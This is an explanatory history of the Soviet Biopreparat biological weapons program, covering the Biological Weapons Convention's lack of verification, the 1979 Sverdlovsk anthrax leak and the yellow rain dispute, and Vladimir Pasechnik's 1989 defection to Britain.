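# How defectors exposed the Soviet Biopreparat program, and why the 1992 US–UK–Russian inspections failed

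## The ban on biological weapons and the program hidden behind it

Biopreparat was a Soviet organization, founded in the early 1970s, that secretly researched and produced biological weapons while operating as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. It was the largest part of the biggest known biological weapons program, which violated a treaty that Soviet diplomats had helped to write. Western governments had suspected a violation for years, but they learned its scale from two senior managers who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a series of site visits to confirm that the program had ended. The arrangement had lapsed by 1996, and Russia's military biological laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

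### What the treaty forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on April 10, 1972 and entered into force on March 26, 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons in war, so a state could still make and store them. Under Article I of the BWC, as printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", nor weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile ends. Article II gave each member nine months to destroy whatever it had.

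This wording makes purpose the test. The treaty doesn't list forbidden germs or machines, because nearly everything in a weapons program is dual-use, meaning it can serve peaceful or military ends. Vaccine makers and weapons plants both grow dangerous bacteria in fermenters. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, notes that research on treating an infection can also help someone who wants to cause one. Finding a fermenter, or even a freezer full of anthrax cultures, therefore doesn't establish a breach. That depends on what the owners intend and on whether the quantities are larger than any peaceful plan can explain. Inspectors also can't keep accounts of material as they do with uranium, because a small sample of living organisms can be grown into a stockpile within weeks.

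### What a suspicious member can do

A member that suspects another of cheating has two formal routes. Article V obliges members to consult one another and cooperate to solve any problem. In 1980 the members agreed that any of them could also call an expert meeting open to all. Nobody did so until 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest. That meeting ended without a verdict, according to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

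Article VI allows a complaint to the UN Security Council, with whatever evidence the accuser has. The Council may then open an investigation, and treaty members must cooperate with it. But any of the Council's five permanent members, which then included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. UNIDIR thinks this is probably why no government took the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk to the Council. Forty years after that outbreak, no government had asked the Council to investigate anything under the treaty. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) still recommended that members work out how such a complaint should proceed.

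The drafters deliberately left out on-site inspection. Frederick Mulley, a British Foreign Office minister, told the Geneva disarmament talks in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was impossible for these weapons. Instead, the British draft treaty of 1969 would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that someone had used biological weapons and report to the Security Council. The Americans and Soviets, who negotiated the final text, dropped even that and sent complaints straight to the Council.

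Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, set out the American reasoning in the spring of 1971. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, he reported that inspection could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". He added that the weapons were of doubtful use anyway, and that every agency accepted complaint procedures as the only achievable system. Nixon had renounced America's own biological weapons in November 1969, so even a treaty without inspectors would bind other countries to do what the United States had already done alone.

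Accounts differ on whether the British draft provided for on-site verification. Milton Leitenberg of the University of Maryland, co-author of the longest history of the Soviet program, writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the two superpowers deleted it from the British text. Kissinger, who had both drafts in front of him, wrote that neither provided for it. His account is the better evidence, and Leitenberg may be thinking of the Secretary-General's inquiry. When the General Assembly endorsed the convention in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, France abstained, in part because it found the international controls inadequate.

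Article XIV of the treaty names the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as depositaries, the governments that receive other countries' ratifications and keep members informed. The treaty could not enter into force until all three and nineteen other countries had ratified it. A depositary's duties are clerical and include no power to investigate anyone. The role mattered more politically, because the three had also written the treaty. A Soviet violation was therefore a breach by one of the treaty's depositaries, and in 1990 the other two raised the matter with Moscow themselves.

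### The expansion of 1971

At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the text of the ban, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the Soviet offensive program, by Leitenberg's account. "Offensive" here means work on usable weapons rather than on vaccines, detection and other defense. The Soviet Union had run such a program since 1928, but by the late 1960s it was achieving little, and some in the military thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, puts much of the blame on the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose doctrines had kept genetics out of Soviet biology for decades. The expanded program was meant to catch up by applying genetic engineering, then just emerging in the West, to bacteria and viruses of military interest.

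The exact dates are uncertain. Zilinskas, who wrote the long history with Leitenberg, places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and describes a top secret 1971 edict that ordered the creation of Biopreparat. An online guide by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) dates the organization to a 1973 decree. Both can be right if Biopreparat was ordered in 1971 but not established until 1973.

The Defense Ministry commanded the program. Its General Staff abolished the directorate that had run the older program and replaced it with the 15th Directorate, under the same general, Yefim Smirnov. The 15th Directorate had three military institutes, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and an open-air test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat also answered to the 15th Directorate, although on paper Biopreparat belonged to the civilian agency for the microbiological industry. Leitenberg's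 lecture slides, published by CISSM, his research center at the University of Maryland, list Biopreparat's main sites: an institute for bacteria at Obolensk, one for viruses at Koltsovo in Siberia (known as Vector), one in Leningrad that Pasechnik directed, one for immunology at Lyubuchany, and a development and production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

The Agriculture Ministry also took part, working on diseases of crops and livestock under the code name Ekology. The Health Ministry contributed through its network of anti-plague institutes, and the Academy of Sciences through four of its main institutes. The Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised all Soviet weapons development, oversaw the entire program.

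Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, besides the island. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) gives a similar count of 47 nonmilitary sites and five military ones.

The two usual estimates of the program's staff, 60,000 and 70,000, are not independent, because both come from Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy chief from 1988 to 1992. GAO got the lower number from him. Tucker reports the higher one with a breakdown: 40,000 people in Biopreparat (about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers), 15,000 in the military institutes, 10,000 under the Agriculture Ministry, and smaller groups elsewhere. Alibek (1999), in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and that Biopreparat made up more than half of the program. If those 32,000 were all of Biopreparat's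 staff, the total must have been under 64,000, which fits the lower estimate better.

All these figures cover everyone on the payroll, including technicians and support staff. Far fewer people could have built a weapon. An official at the Moscow center that gave research grants to former weapons scientists estimated for GAO that up to 5,000 senior scientists had knowledge that was at serious risk of spreading, and that another 10,000 people had relevant skills.

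The complex included at least seven or eight "mobilization" plants kept ready for wartime production. Leitenberg writes that within a year of an order from Moscow, they could together have begun producing agents by the thousands of tons. Tucker gives a far lower capacity for 1987, 200 kilograms of dried bacteria a week, or about ten tons a year. The two may be counting different products or different plants, and neither explains how he arrived at his number. At either capacity, such plants were a problem for the treaty, because a standby factory can sit idle or make civilian goods for years, and there may be no illegal stock to find until the order comes.

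### Cover stories and compartments

Dozens of large institutes were impossible to hide, so Soviet officials gave them cover stories, which they called legends. According to CISSM's slides, Biopreparat used two. The open legend, told to the local population, was that an institute did civilian work. About 15 percent of the work really was civilian, which kept the story plausible. The closed legend was that the institute was secretly developing defenses against biological attack. Only people with a special "F" clearance were officially told that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance.

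It is harder to say how many others guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later remarked that only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for. The authorities tried to discourage guessing. Institutes had post office box numbers for addresses, and each had two KGB departments that controlled its documents and communications. *Pravda* reported the BWC's entry into force but did not print Article I or II. Biopreparat scientists have since claimed that nobody told them about the treaty. Scientists in the military institutes knew about it, and their superiors assured them that the Americans were breaking it too.

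The same compartments limited what any defector could later reveal. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers had no clearance for high-level decisions. When he and Leitenberg asked former weapons scientists how the military had planned to use the weapons, the scientists offered educated guesses, many of which named China as the target. Leitenberg bases his own view on the delivery systems. Because these could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, he concludes that the targets must have been Europe, NATO's forces there, and China. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Zilinskas and Leitenberg's 921-page history, Carus (2014) counted the weapons themselves and the plans for using them among the biggest gaps in outsiders' knowledge.

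### Why Moscow chose to cheat

The Soviet papers on the decision remain classified, so every explanation of it rests on interviews, memoirs and inference. The most common one begins with scientists who needed money. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a gifted chemist, a rising party member and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. Pasechnik said friends in the Academy of Sciences had told him about a memorandum that Ovchinnikov sent to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik had not read it himself. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal. Still, nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought Ovchinnikov was the most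 influential person behind the expansion.

As a chemist, Ovchinnikov could not order a weapons program. Zilinskas argues that the General Staff made the real decision and that Smirnov, whose directorate was under threat, used Ovchinnikov's proposal to win over the doubters. The generals were used to copying American technology. They believed that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, they had just fought border clashes with China, and no adversary could defend against a weapon it did not know about. Zilinskas lists the program's good chance of staying secret as one of six factors behind the decision. Because the treaty provided for no inspections, Moscow could sign it, keep the program and appear to comply.

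Soviet leaders may also have doubted that the Americans had ended their biological weapons program. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former US weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers routinely told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program continued. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false, but that people below them may have believed it.

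From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons work. After Nixon's announcement of November 1969, they also used a double agent to tell it that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive biological program. Some Soviet officials may have heard the claim this way. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of the operation until 1971, and it had ended by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee's decision.

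Leitenberg and Zilinskas at first took the operation's effects seriously. According to the Bangor Daily News, they wrote in their 2012 book that the false belief in an American effort "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, and FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book, reports that they called the operation "a horrendous mistake". Two years later Leitenberg still thought the operation foolish but had concluded that it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained never mention it, and Soviet intelligence never found a place in the United States where such a program could have been running. His interviews with former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists supported the same conclusion, and according to his slides, no informant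 had heard of the operation.

These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but they don't settle the question. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision, and a double agent's report would have gone to a handful of intelligence officers and generals, few of whom have ever talked. Older evidence also hints that perceptions of American work could influence Soviet policy. Raymond Garthoff, a former US intelligence analyst, found an archive index entry for a secret decree of August 1967 that reviewed the American chemical and biological program and called for Soviet preparations to match. The strongest support for Leitenberg's view is that the scientists' desire for funds and Smirnov's need to save his program would explain the decision without any FBI involvement.

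### Timeline, 1972 to 1996

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 10, 1972 | The BWC opens for signature; the Soviet Union signs. |
| 1973 | A party and government decree creates Biopreparat. |
| March 26, 1975 | The BWC enters into force. |
| 1979 | Anthrax kills dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. |
| September 1986 | BWC members agree to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures. |
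| November 1986 | The Politburo discusses destroying the weapons stockpile while keeping the rest of the program. |
| October 1989 | Pasechnik defects to Britain. |
| May 1990 | The United States and Britain deliver a joint démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, in Moscow. |
| 1991 | American and British teams make their first visits to Soviet sites; in December the Soviet Union dissolves. |
| April 11, 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin decrees an end to the offensive program. |
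| September 14, 1992 | The United States, Britain and Russia issue the joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement. |
| Fall 1992 | Alibek defects to the United States. |
| 1992–1994 | Site visits take place under the agreement. |
| 1996 | The three governments stop negotiating over further visits. |

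## Remote intelligence and the Sverdlovsk outbreak, before 1989

Until Pasechnik defected, Western governments had no senior witness to the Soviet program. They relied on satellite photographs, intercepted communications, emigrants' accounts and Soviet scientific publications. By the mid-to-late 1980s, this evidence had convinced British intelligence that Moscow had a large secret offensive program. Christopher Davis, who joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, said in *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for the PBS series Frontline, that analysts knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail about weapons. The evidence rarely persuaded outsiders, because almost every item also had an innocent explanation.

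### Signs with an innocent explanation

Satellite photographs showed activity around a site but not the reason for it. In early 1980 American analysts reexamined images and intercepts from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, and learned that the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified reports, describes these as possible signs of a serious accident. But Soviet doctors later said that the roadblocks had kept uninspected meat out of the city, and any health service would disinfect after an anthrax outbreak.

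Emigrants mostly passed on what others had told them. In October 1979 one of them told American intelligence that an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk had killed 40 to 60 people. The CIA judged this insufficient evidence that an illegal weapons stockpile was the cause. Later informants included two dentists who had heard the story from doctors they knew, and others who spoke of an explosion at a chemical factory. By the fall of 1980 unofficial estimates of the dead ran as high as 2,000, but the first estimate of 40 to 60 turned out to be the closest. The military was to blame in all the rumors, but people living beside a secret army compound might well have blamed it for any epidemic.

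Published science was just as ambiguous. In 1944 thousands of peasants in the Orenburg district died after eating bread made from moldy grain, and the Soviet leadership ordered intensive research into the poisons that such molds produce. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, reports that American analysts later suspected this research had led to a weapon. It may have, but the deaths alone gave the government good reason to fund the same work.

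In a public report in 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, argued that the Soviet effort was too big for any reasonable protective or peaceful purpose. This was the right argument, because whether a program was legal under the treaty depended on its purpose and the quantities involved, and the conclusion was correct. But it could convince only people who accepted the DIA's account of what went on inside the buildings. The program's size also fit Biopreparat's cover story, since the Soviet Union was openly trying to build a modern biotechnology industry.

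### The outbreak and two explanations

Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin, from handling infected animals or hides, and more rarely by eating infected meat or inhaling the bacterium's spores. In April and May 1979 it killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. The first of them fell ill on April 4. Doctors gathered the patients in one hospital, and the city buried the dead in one part of a cemetery, in coffins packed with chlorinated lime. Clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible. Posters and newspapers warned residents about uninspected meat.

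The first detailed report in the West appeared in January 1980 in *Possev*, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt. Its anonymous author described an explosion at a military site and estimated that about a thousand people had died. In March an interagency committee in Washington reviewed all the evidence the United States had. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records the committee's conclusion that the disease was probably anthrax of the lungs and came from an accident at the military site. The committee inferred from the number of people who fell ill that the site had held more of the agent than any peaceful purpose required. It therefore saw "a high probability" that Sverdlovsk still had an active biological warfare program. The State Department dissented in part. It agreed that the accident pointed to weapons stocks but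 saw too little evidence that the site was currently producing them.

The committee inferred the amount of anthrax released from the number of victims, and the purpose of the site from that amount. But nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how many victims there were.

On March 17, 1980, the American embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident* (1980) gives the text of the answer, which came three days later. The Foreign Ministry said there had been an "ordinary outbreak" of anthrax among animals and that people had caught the intestinal form from meat sold without veterinary checks. It denied that there had been any quarantine and said the matter had nothing to do with the BWC. It also objected to the timing, because the treaty's members were then holding their first review conference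 in Geneva. The American diplomat who received the reply said the conference was exactly why Washington had to raise the matter at once.

Officials in Washington had meanwhile leaked the story, and some observers thought the publicity ruined any chance of a quiet settlement. In October Secretary of State Edmund Muskie tried again, handing the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a paper that proposed talks among experts and mentioned "possible multilateral action" under the treaty. Muskie reported in *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* that Dobrynin said the two sides had discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" and saw no use in discussing it further.

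### Why tainted meat seemed plausible

The best-known American doubter was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of the ban on biological weapons. The CIA asked him to examine the evidence in 1980. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, much longer than experts then expected after a single release of spores, so government analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the same cloud. Meselson pointed out that the intelligence reports contained no sign of intestinal anthrax, and he concluded that the sources, mostly people repeating what Soviet doctors had said, were unreliable. He also learned that Donald Ellis, an American exchange scientist, had worked in Sverdlovsk in the spring of the outbreak and noticed nothing unusual. This was weak evidence, since about a hundred patients are easy to miss in a city of over a million.

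In August 1986 Soviet officials let Meselson meet four physicians in Moscow who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. Two of them and another colleague toured the United States in April 1988 and spoke to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists. Meselson (1988) set out their account in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They said a plant near the city had failed to sterilize a 29-ton batch of bone meal properly and sold it as animal feed from March 25. By their account, livestock in nearby villages caught anthrax, and the owners sold the meat privately. The doctors counted 79 patients with the intestinal form, of whom 64 died, and 17 with the skin form. They showed photographs of damaged intestines.

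They also had explanations for odd details. They said that almost a third of the intestinal cases were workers at a ceramics factory that had bought infected carcasses. Only one child fell ill, supposedly because families saved scarce meat for whoever did the heaviest work and schools served inspected food.

Meselson called the Soviet account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks, and there were good reasons to take it seriously. Anthrax was common in the region's livestock, and in 1927 infected sausage had probably killed 27 people in another Soviet city. Symptoms alone cannot reliably show whether a person ate or inhaled anthrax. The American case was mostly classified, so outside scientists could not check it.

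Meselson had heard only from Soviet officials and doctors working under them. When he asked what the military site was for, Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister, referred him to the Defense Ministry. Meselson nevertheless wrote that more Soviet documents might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The CIA had already taken the opposite view in a May 1988 report whose title ended with the words "The Deception Continues". Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, and when he eventually went, he found the evidence that proved him wrong.

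### Where the victims were on April 2

Matthew Meselson went to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 with a team of American and Russian researchers, and returned in August 1993. Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, had just said publicly that the military was to blame, without giving details. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to work out who had fallen ill. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up from KGB files to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and the notes that local pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies. They dropped three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man. This gave 66 deaths, close to the number Soviet doctors had reported, though the doctors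 had given the wrong cause. The team also traced 11 survivors.

The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families. She mainly wanted to learn where each patient had been in the days before falling ill. Most had lived and worked in the south of the city, but of the patients whose home and workplace the team knew, nine had neither lived nor worked there. Five of these nine had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. One man's diary confirmed that the classes began on the morning of Monday, April 2. The reservists went home every evening, so if they caught anthrax at the base, they must have caught it during the day that week.

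The team then mapped where 66 patients, dead and surviving, had probably been during the day that week. It placed workers at their workplaces, reservists at the base, and pensioners, night workers and the unemployed at home. Fifty-seven of the 66 fell within a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it, so the team mapped them at home instead, which brought the total to 60. That adjustment slightly favors the hypothesis, but the pattern is clear without it. Of the other six, three had jobs, such as truck driver, that could have taken them into the strip.

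Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages outside the city. All six lay on the same line, the farthest 50 kilometers from Compound 19.

For its last piece of evidence, the team obtained the Sverdlovsk airport's weather records from an American archive and looked for times when the wind had blown along the line. Between the reservists' arrival and the first illness, it had done so only on April 2, from before dawn until evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of the readings showed such a wind. The first person fell ill on April 4, and the first animal with a documented diagnosis died on April 5.

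Infected meat could not have caused this pattern. It would have sickened people according to where they bought and ate their food, which does not explain why men from other districts fell ill after attending classes at one army base. It also does not explain why cases extended 50 kilometers downwind. If the Soviet account were true, the animals would have fallen ill well before the people, but the documented cases began at almost the same time. Separately, the Russian pathologists who had done the autopsies published findings in 1993 showing that the victims had inhaled the bacterium.

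The study also explained how a single release could have caused the entire epidemic, even though cases appeared over many weeks. Old experiments on animals had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for that long before causing disease. American analysts had been right about the leak and had not needed their additional theory about meat.

None of the inhalation cases was under 24, which remained unexplained, though older people may be more susceptible. The team interviewed no one inside Compound 19, where five of the dead had lived. The head of a Russian government committee objected that a leak should have struck hardest right beside its source. Meselson and colleagues answered that a drifting cloud grows wider as it thins, so it reaches more people farther out.

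The map could not show what Compound 19 was for. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the BWC allows, and an accident during such work could also have caused a leak. The size of the leak might have helped settle the question, but the researchers had to estimate it from assumptions about how easily people become infected, and two reasonable assumptions gave estimates that differed by a factor of 150. Even the higher estimate was an amount that a small laboratory might handle, and the DIA's 1986 estimate was about ten thousand times larger. William Patrick, a veteran of the former American weapons program, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented his figures. The evidence for the leak's location and date is much stronger than the evidence for either estimate of its size, and the 1994 article left open what work the compound had been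 doing.

### Yellow rain

Nobody had this map in the 1980s, and people judged the charge over Sverdlovsk partly by its association with a much weaker accusation made in 1981. On September 13 of that year, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in Berlin that the Soviet Union had supplied its allies in Laos and Cambodia with mycotoxins, poisons made by molds, and had used them itself in Afghanistan. Because the BWC covers toxins as well as germs, he was also accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty.

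Much of the evidence came from the Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands who had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War. Refugees in Thailand described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain, after which people and animals sickened and died. The Congressional Research Service (1983) noted that the public evidence was mostly eyewitness and second-hand accounts, though the government had added laboratory results and two contaminated Soviet gas masks from Afghanistan. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, provided the key laboratory result when he reported mycotoxins in leaves from the site of an alleged attack in Cambodia. An American intelligence estimate of February 1982 called the case for a Soviet role "thoroughly convincing", though not scientific proof.

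The case for yellow rain as a weapon had begun to weaken a month earlier, when a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defense laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined a hundred or more samples, and all were mostly pollen, according to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008). American officials suggested that the Soviets had added the pollen to help the poison stay in the body. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that it came from plants common in Southeast Asia. She also found that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf, whereas a factory product would have been more uniform.

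Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied bees in Thailand, recognized bee droppings from the description of yellow rain. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai colleague saw wild honeybees, flying almost too high to notice, cover an acre or more with yellow spots within minutes. The newspaper report *Scientists call "yellow rain" claim a lot of old bee faeces* said that a dropping once hit Meselson in the middle of the forehead.

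Other laboratories could not confirm the chemical evidence either. Porton Down tested about 70 samples and found no mycotoxins, even in portions of material that Mirocha had reported as positive. A US Army laboratory found none in more than 80 samples. Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins could have broken down in storage, which was possible for samples stored for months. They also objected that bees could not explain the reported deaths or why the reports matched known military operations. The critics attributed the deaths to disease, spoiled food and ordinary weapons.

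The refugee interviews were also weak evidence. American officials had asked leading questions and let Hmong leaders choose the witnesses. When a joint team from the State and Defense Departments questioned some of the same refugees again between 1983 and 1985, it found little or no confirmation of the earlier accounts.

Most outside scientists came to reject the charge. Meselson and Robinson consider it discredited, while Tucker thinks some unidentified chemical may have been used. Tucker's possibility is hard to exclude, but it would not support Haig's claim about mycotoxins. Nobody ever recovered a shell or bomb contaminated with them. Even Alibek, who was free to confirm the claim after he defected, doubted it, though he admitted that he knew little about the Soviet chemical weapons program. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation for Laos and Cambodia, but at his 1991 confirmation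 hearing to head the CIA, Robert Gates conceded that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been false.

The affair weakened the accusation over Sverdlovsk, because both accusations came from the same agencies and relied on second-hand witnesses and secret intelligence. In its introduction to Meselson's 1988 article, the Federation of American Scientists called the evidence for both "largely discredited". Two years earlier, the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a leading source on arms control, had dismissed official references to secret proof of toxin warfare: "It would be wrong to pay any attention to statements of this kind." Davis remembered academics pouring "a lot of cold water" on British and American warnings.

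The Sverdlovsk and yellow rain cases were less alike than the critics assumed. Moscow confirmed that anthrax had killed people in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, so only the cause was in dispute, whereas nobody had established that any toxin attack took place in the yellow rain case. The bee droppings were a good reason to distrust American analysts, but they did not support the Soviet claim that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

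### American findings and the lack of joint action

The US government linked the charge that the Soviets used toxin weapons to the charge that they had an offensive biological weapons program. From 1984, it sent Congress regular reports on Soviet compliance with arms control treaties. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a State Department review of these reports, quotes the first, which found that the Soviets had maintained "an offensive biological warfare program and capabilities" and that they "have repeatedly violated their legal obligations" under the BWC through their part in making, transferring and using toxins. The program did exist, but anyone who disbelieved the claim about toxins had reason to doubt the claim about the program too.

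The American tone softened a little as Soviet officials began to talk about the outbreak. In December 1987 President Ronald Reagan told Congress that the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk was still "inconsistent with information available to us", but he welcomed the new information. In a 1988 cable, the State Department instructed American diplomats to give foreign ministries much the same message and to praise Soviet steps toward openness.

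None of these findings led to joint action by the treaty's members. Some in Washington saw early that allied support might make the charge more credible. In a 1980 memo, *Congressional Consultations on BW Convention Compliance Question*, Earle, the head of the US arms control agency, reported that Clement Zablocki, a senior congressman, wanted the allies to "get out in front". Britain agreed to private talks about Sverdlovsk that August. On yellow rain, more than a dozen countries made their own inquiries, but only Britain, Canada and France publicly endorsed the American charge, and Australia openly doubted it. Britain's endorsement came in December 1982, eleven months after its own laboratory had found the pollen. Most of the others said nothing, which Tucker attributes to unease about Reagan's confrontational policy and fear of wrecking arms control talks.

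The treaty offered little help because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council and members developed the consultation procedure slowly, over three conferences between 1980 and 1991. According to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), a member seeking clarification was to address its request to the depositaries, which included the Soviet Union.

Washington would not release its best intelligence, and the evidence it did release about Sverdlovsk was stronger for a leak than for a weapons program. Even a sympathetic government could accept the American account of the accident and still believe that Compound 19 had been working on defense. According to Davis, British intelligence could not substantiate its own view of the program until Pasechnik arrived in the autumn of 1989.

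## Vladimir Pasechnik's testimony, 1989

Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's main research centers, from its founding in 1974 until he defected to Britain in October 1989. His account persuaded British and American officials that the Soviet Union was developing weapons to spread plague and smallpox in cities, and led to their joint protest in May 1990.

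### A physicist inside Biopreparat

Pasechnik was born in Stalingrad in 1937 and graduated in physics at the top of his class in Leningrad. He then studied the biological uses of polymers, hoping to develop new antibiotics and cancer treatments. When he was 37, the government offered him an institute of his own. According to *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001), the institute came with an unlimited budget for Western equipment and eventually had a staff of 400.

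Nobody told Pasechnik directly what the institute was for. In his first interview, published in the Spectator as *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), he said he had worked it out from top secret documents sent to him. According to his obituary in The Times, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), he became suspicious when military biological warfare officers arrived at the institute. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2010), a history of the last years of the arms race, dates his realization to about 1981. Pasechnik also said that he learned of the treaty violation only after he defected. That is believable, because the Soviet press had not printed the treaty's main prohibitions, but he also had a motive to say it, because he feared the British would try him as a war criminal.

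He stayed for another eight years. According to The Times, he at first accepted that the Soviet Union had to keep pace with American work, but later tried to move his institute into medical research. The authorities refused to let him test a new compound against cancer and instead used it to make plague more potent.

Pasechnik knew his own part of the program in detail and had a good general view of Biopreparat. His institute was in the middle of a city, so it worked with harmless vaccine strains. It developed equipment and production methods for agents that other institutes studied in their dangerous forms. Newsweek's *Planning a Plague* adds that he sat on a committee of institute heads and so knew how the whole organization applied his work. He often toured other institutes with officers of the 15th Directorate, and a fellow scientist remembered him sitting in the front row and writing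 everything down.

Pasechnik knew less about the military's side of the program. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy chief, recalls in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that this reassured officials in Moscow. Pasechnik had never taken part in weapons production, and they expected much of what he could say about it to be hearsay.

### The trip to France

Pasechnik began planning his escape in 1988, but the authorities had never let him travel abroad. His chance came when a deal with a French manufacturer of laboratory equipment required a trip to France. Alibek approved the trip and forgot about it. In late October 1989, while Pasechnik was in France, all the institute directors received a message calling them to a meeting near Moscow. The colleague traveling with Pasechnik flew home alone and found Pasechnik's wife waiting at the airport.

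According to Hoffman, Pasechnik first tried the Canadian embassy in Paris, which turned him away. He feared that Britain or the United States would make him work on biological weapons again, but he had few options left, so he telephoned the British embassy. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, flew him to London and hid him in a house on the coast. His wife and children could join him only later.

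The earliest press reports place the defection in Britain. Urban mentions a business trip there, and Newsweek mentions a scientific conference in London. The evidence for France is much stronger, because Alibek, who had authorized the trip, says it was to France, and most later accounts agree with him.

### What he told the British

On Friday, October 27, Brian Jones of the Defence Intelligence Staff handed his subordinate Christopher Davis a one-page summary of what the new defector was saying. Davis noticed the word "plague". British analysts had assumed that any Soviet program was meant to produce a better battlefield weapon, perhaps a toxin for use against nearby troops. Plague is poorly suited to that use because infected soldiers can keep fighting until they fall ill. But it spreads from person to person, so an attack on a city could start an epidemic. Davis concluded at once that the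 program was at least partly strategic, intended to decide a whole war by striking the enemy's homeland.

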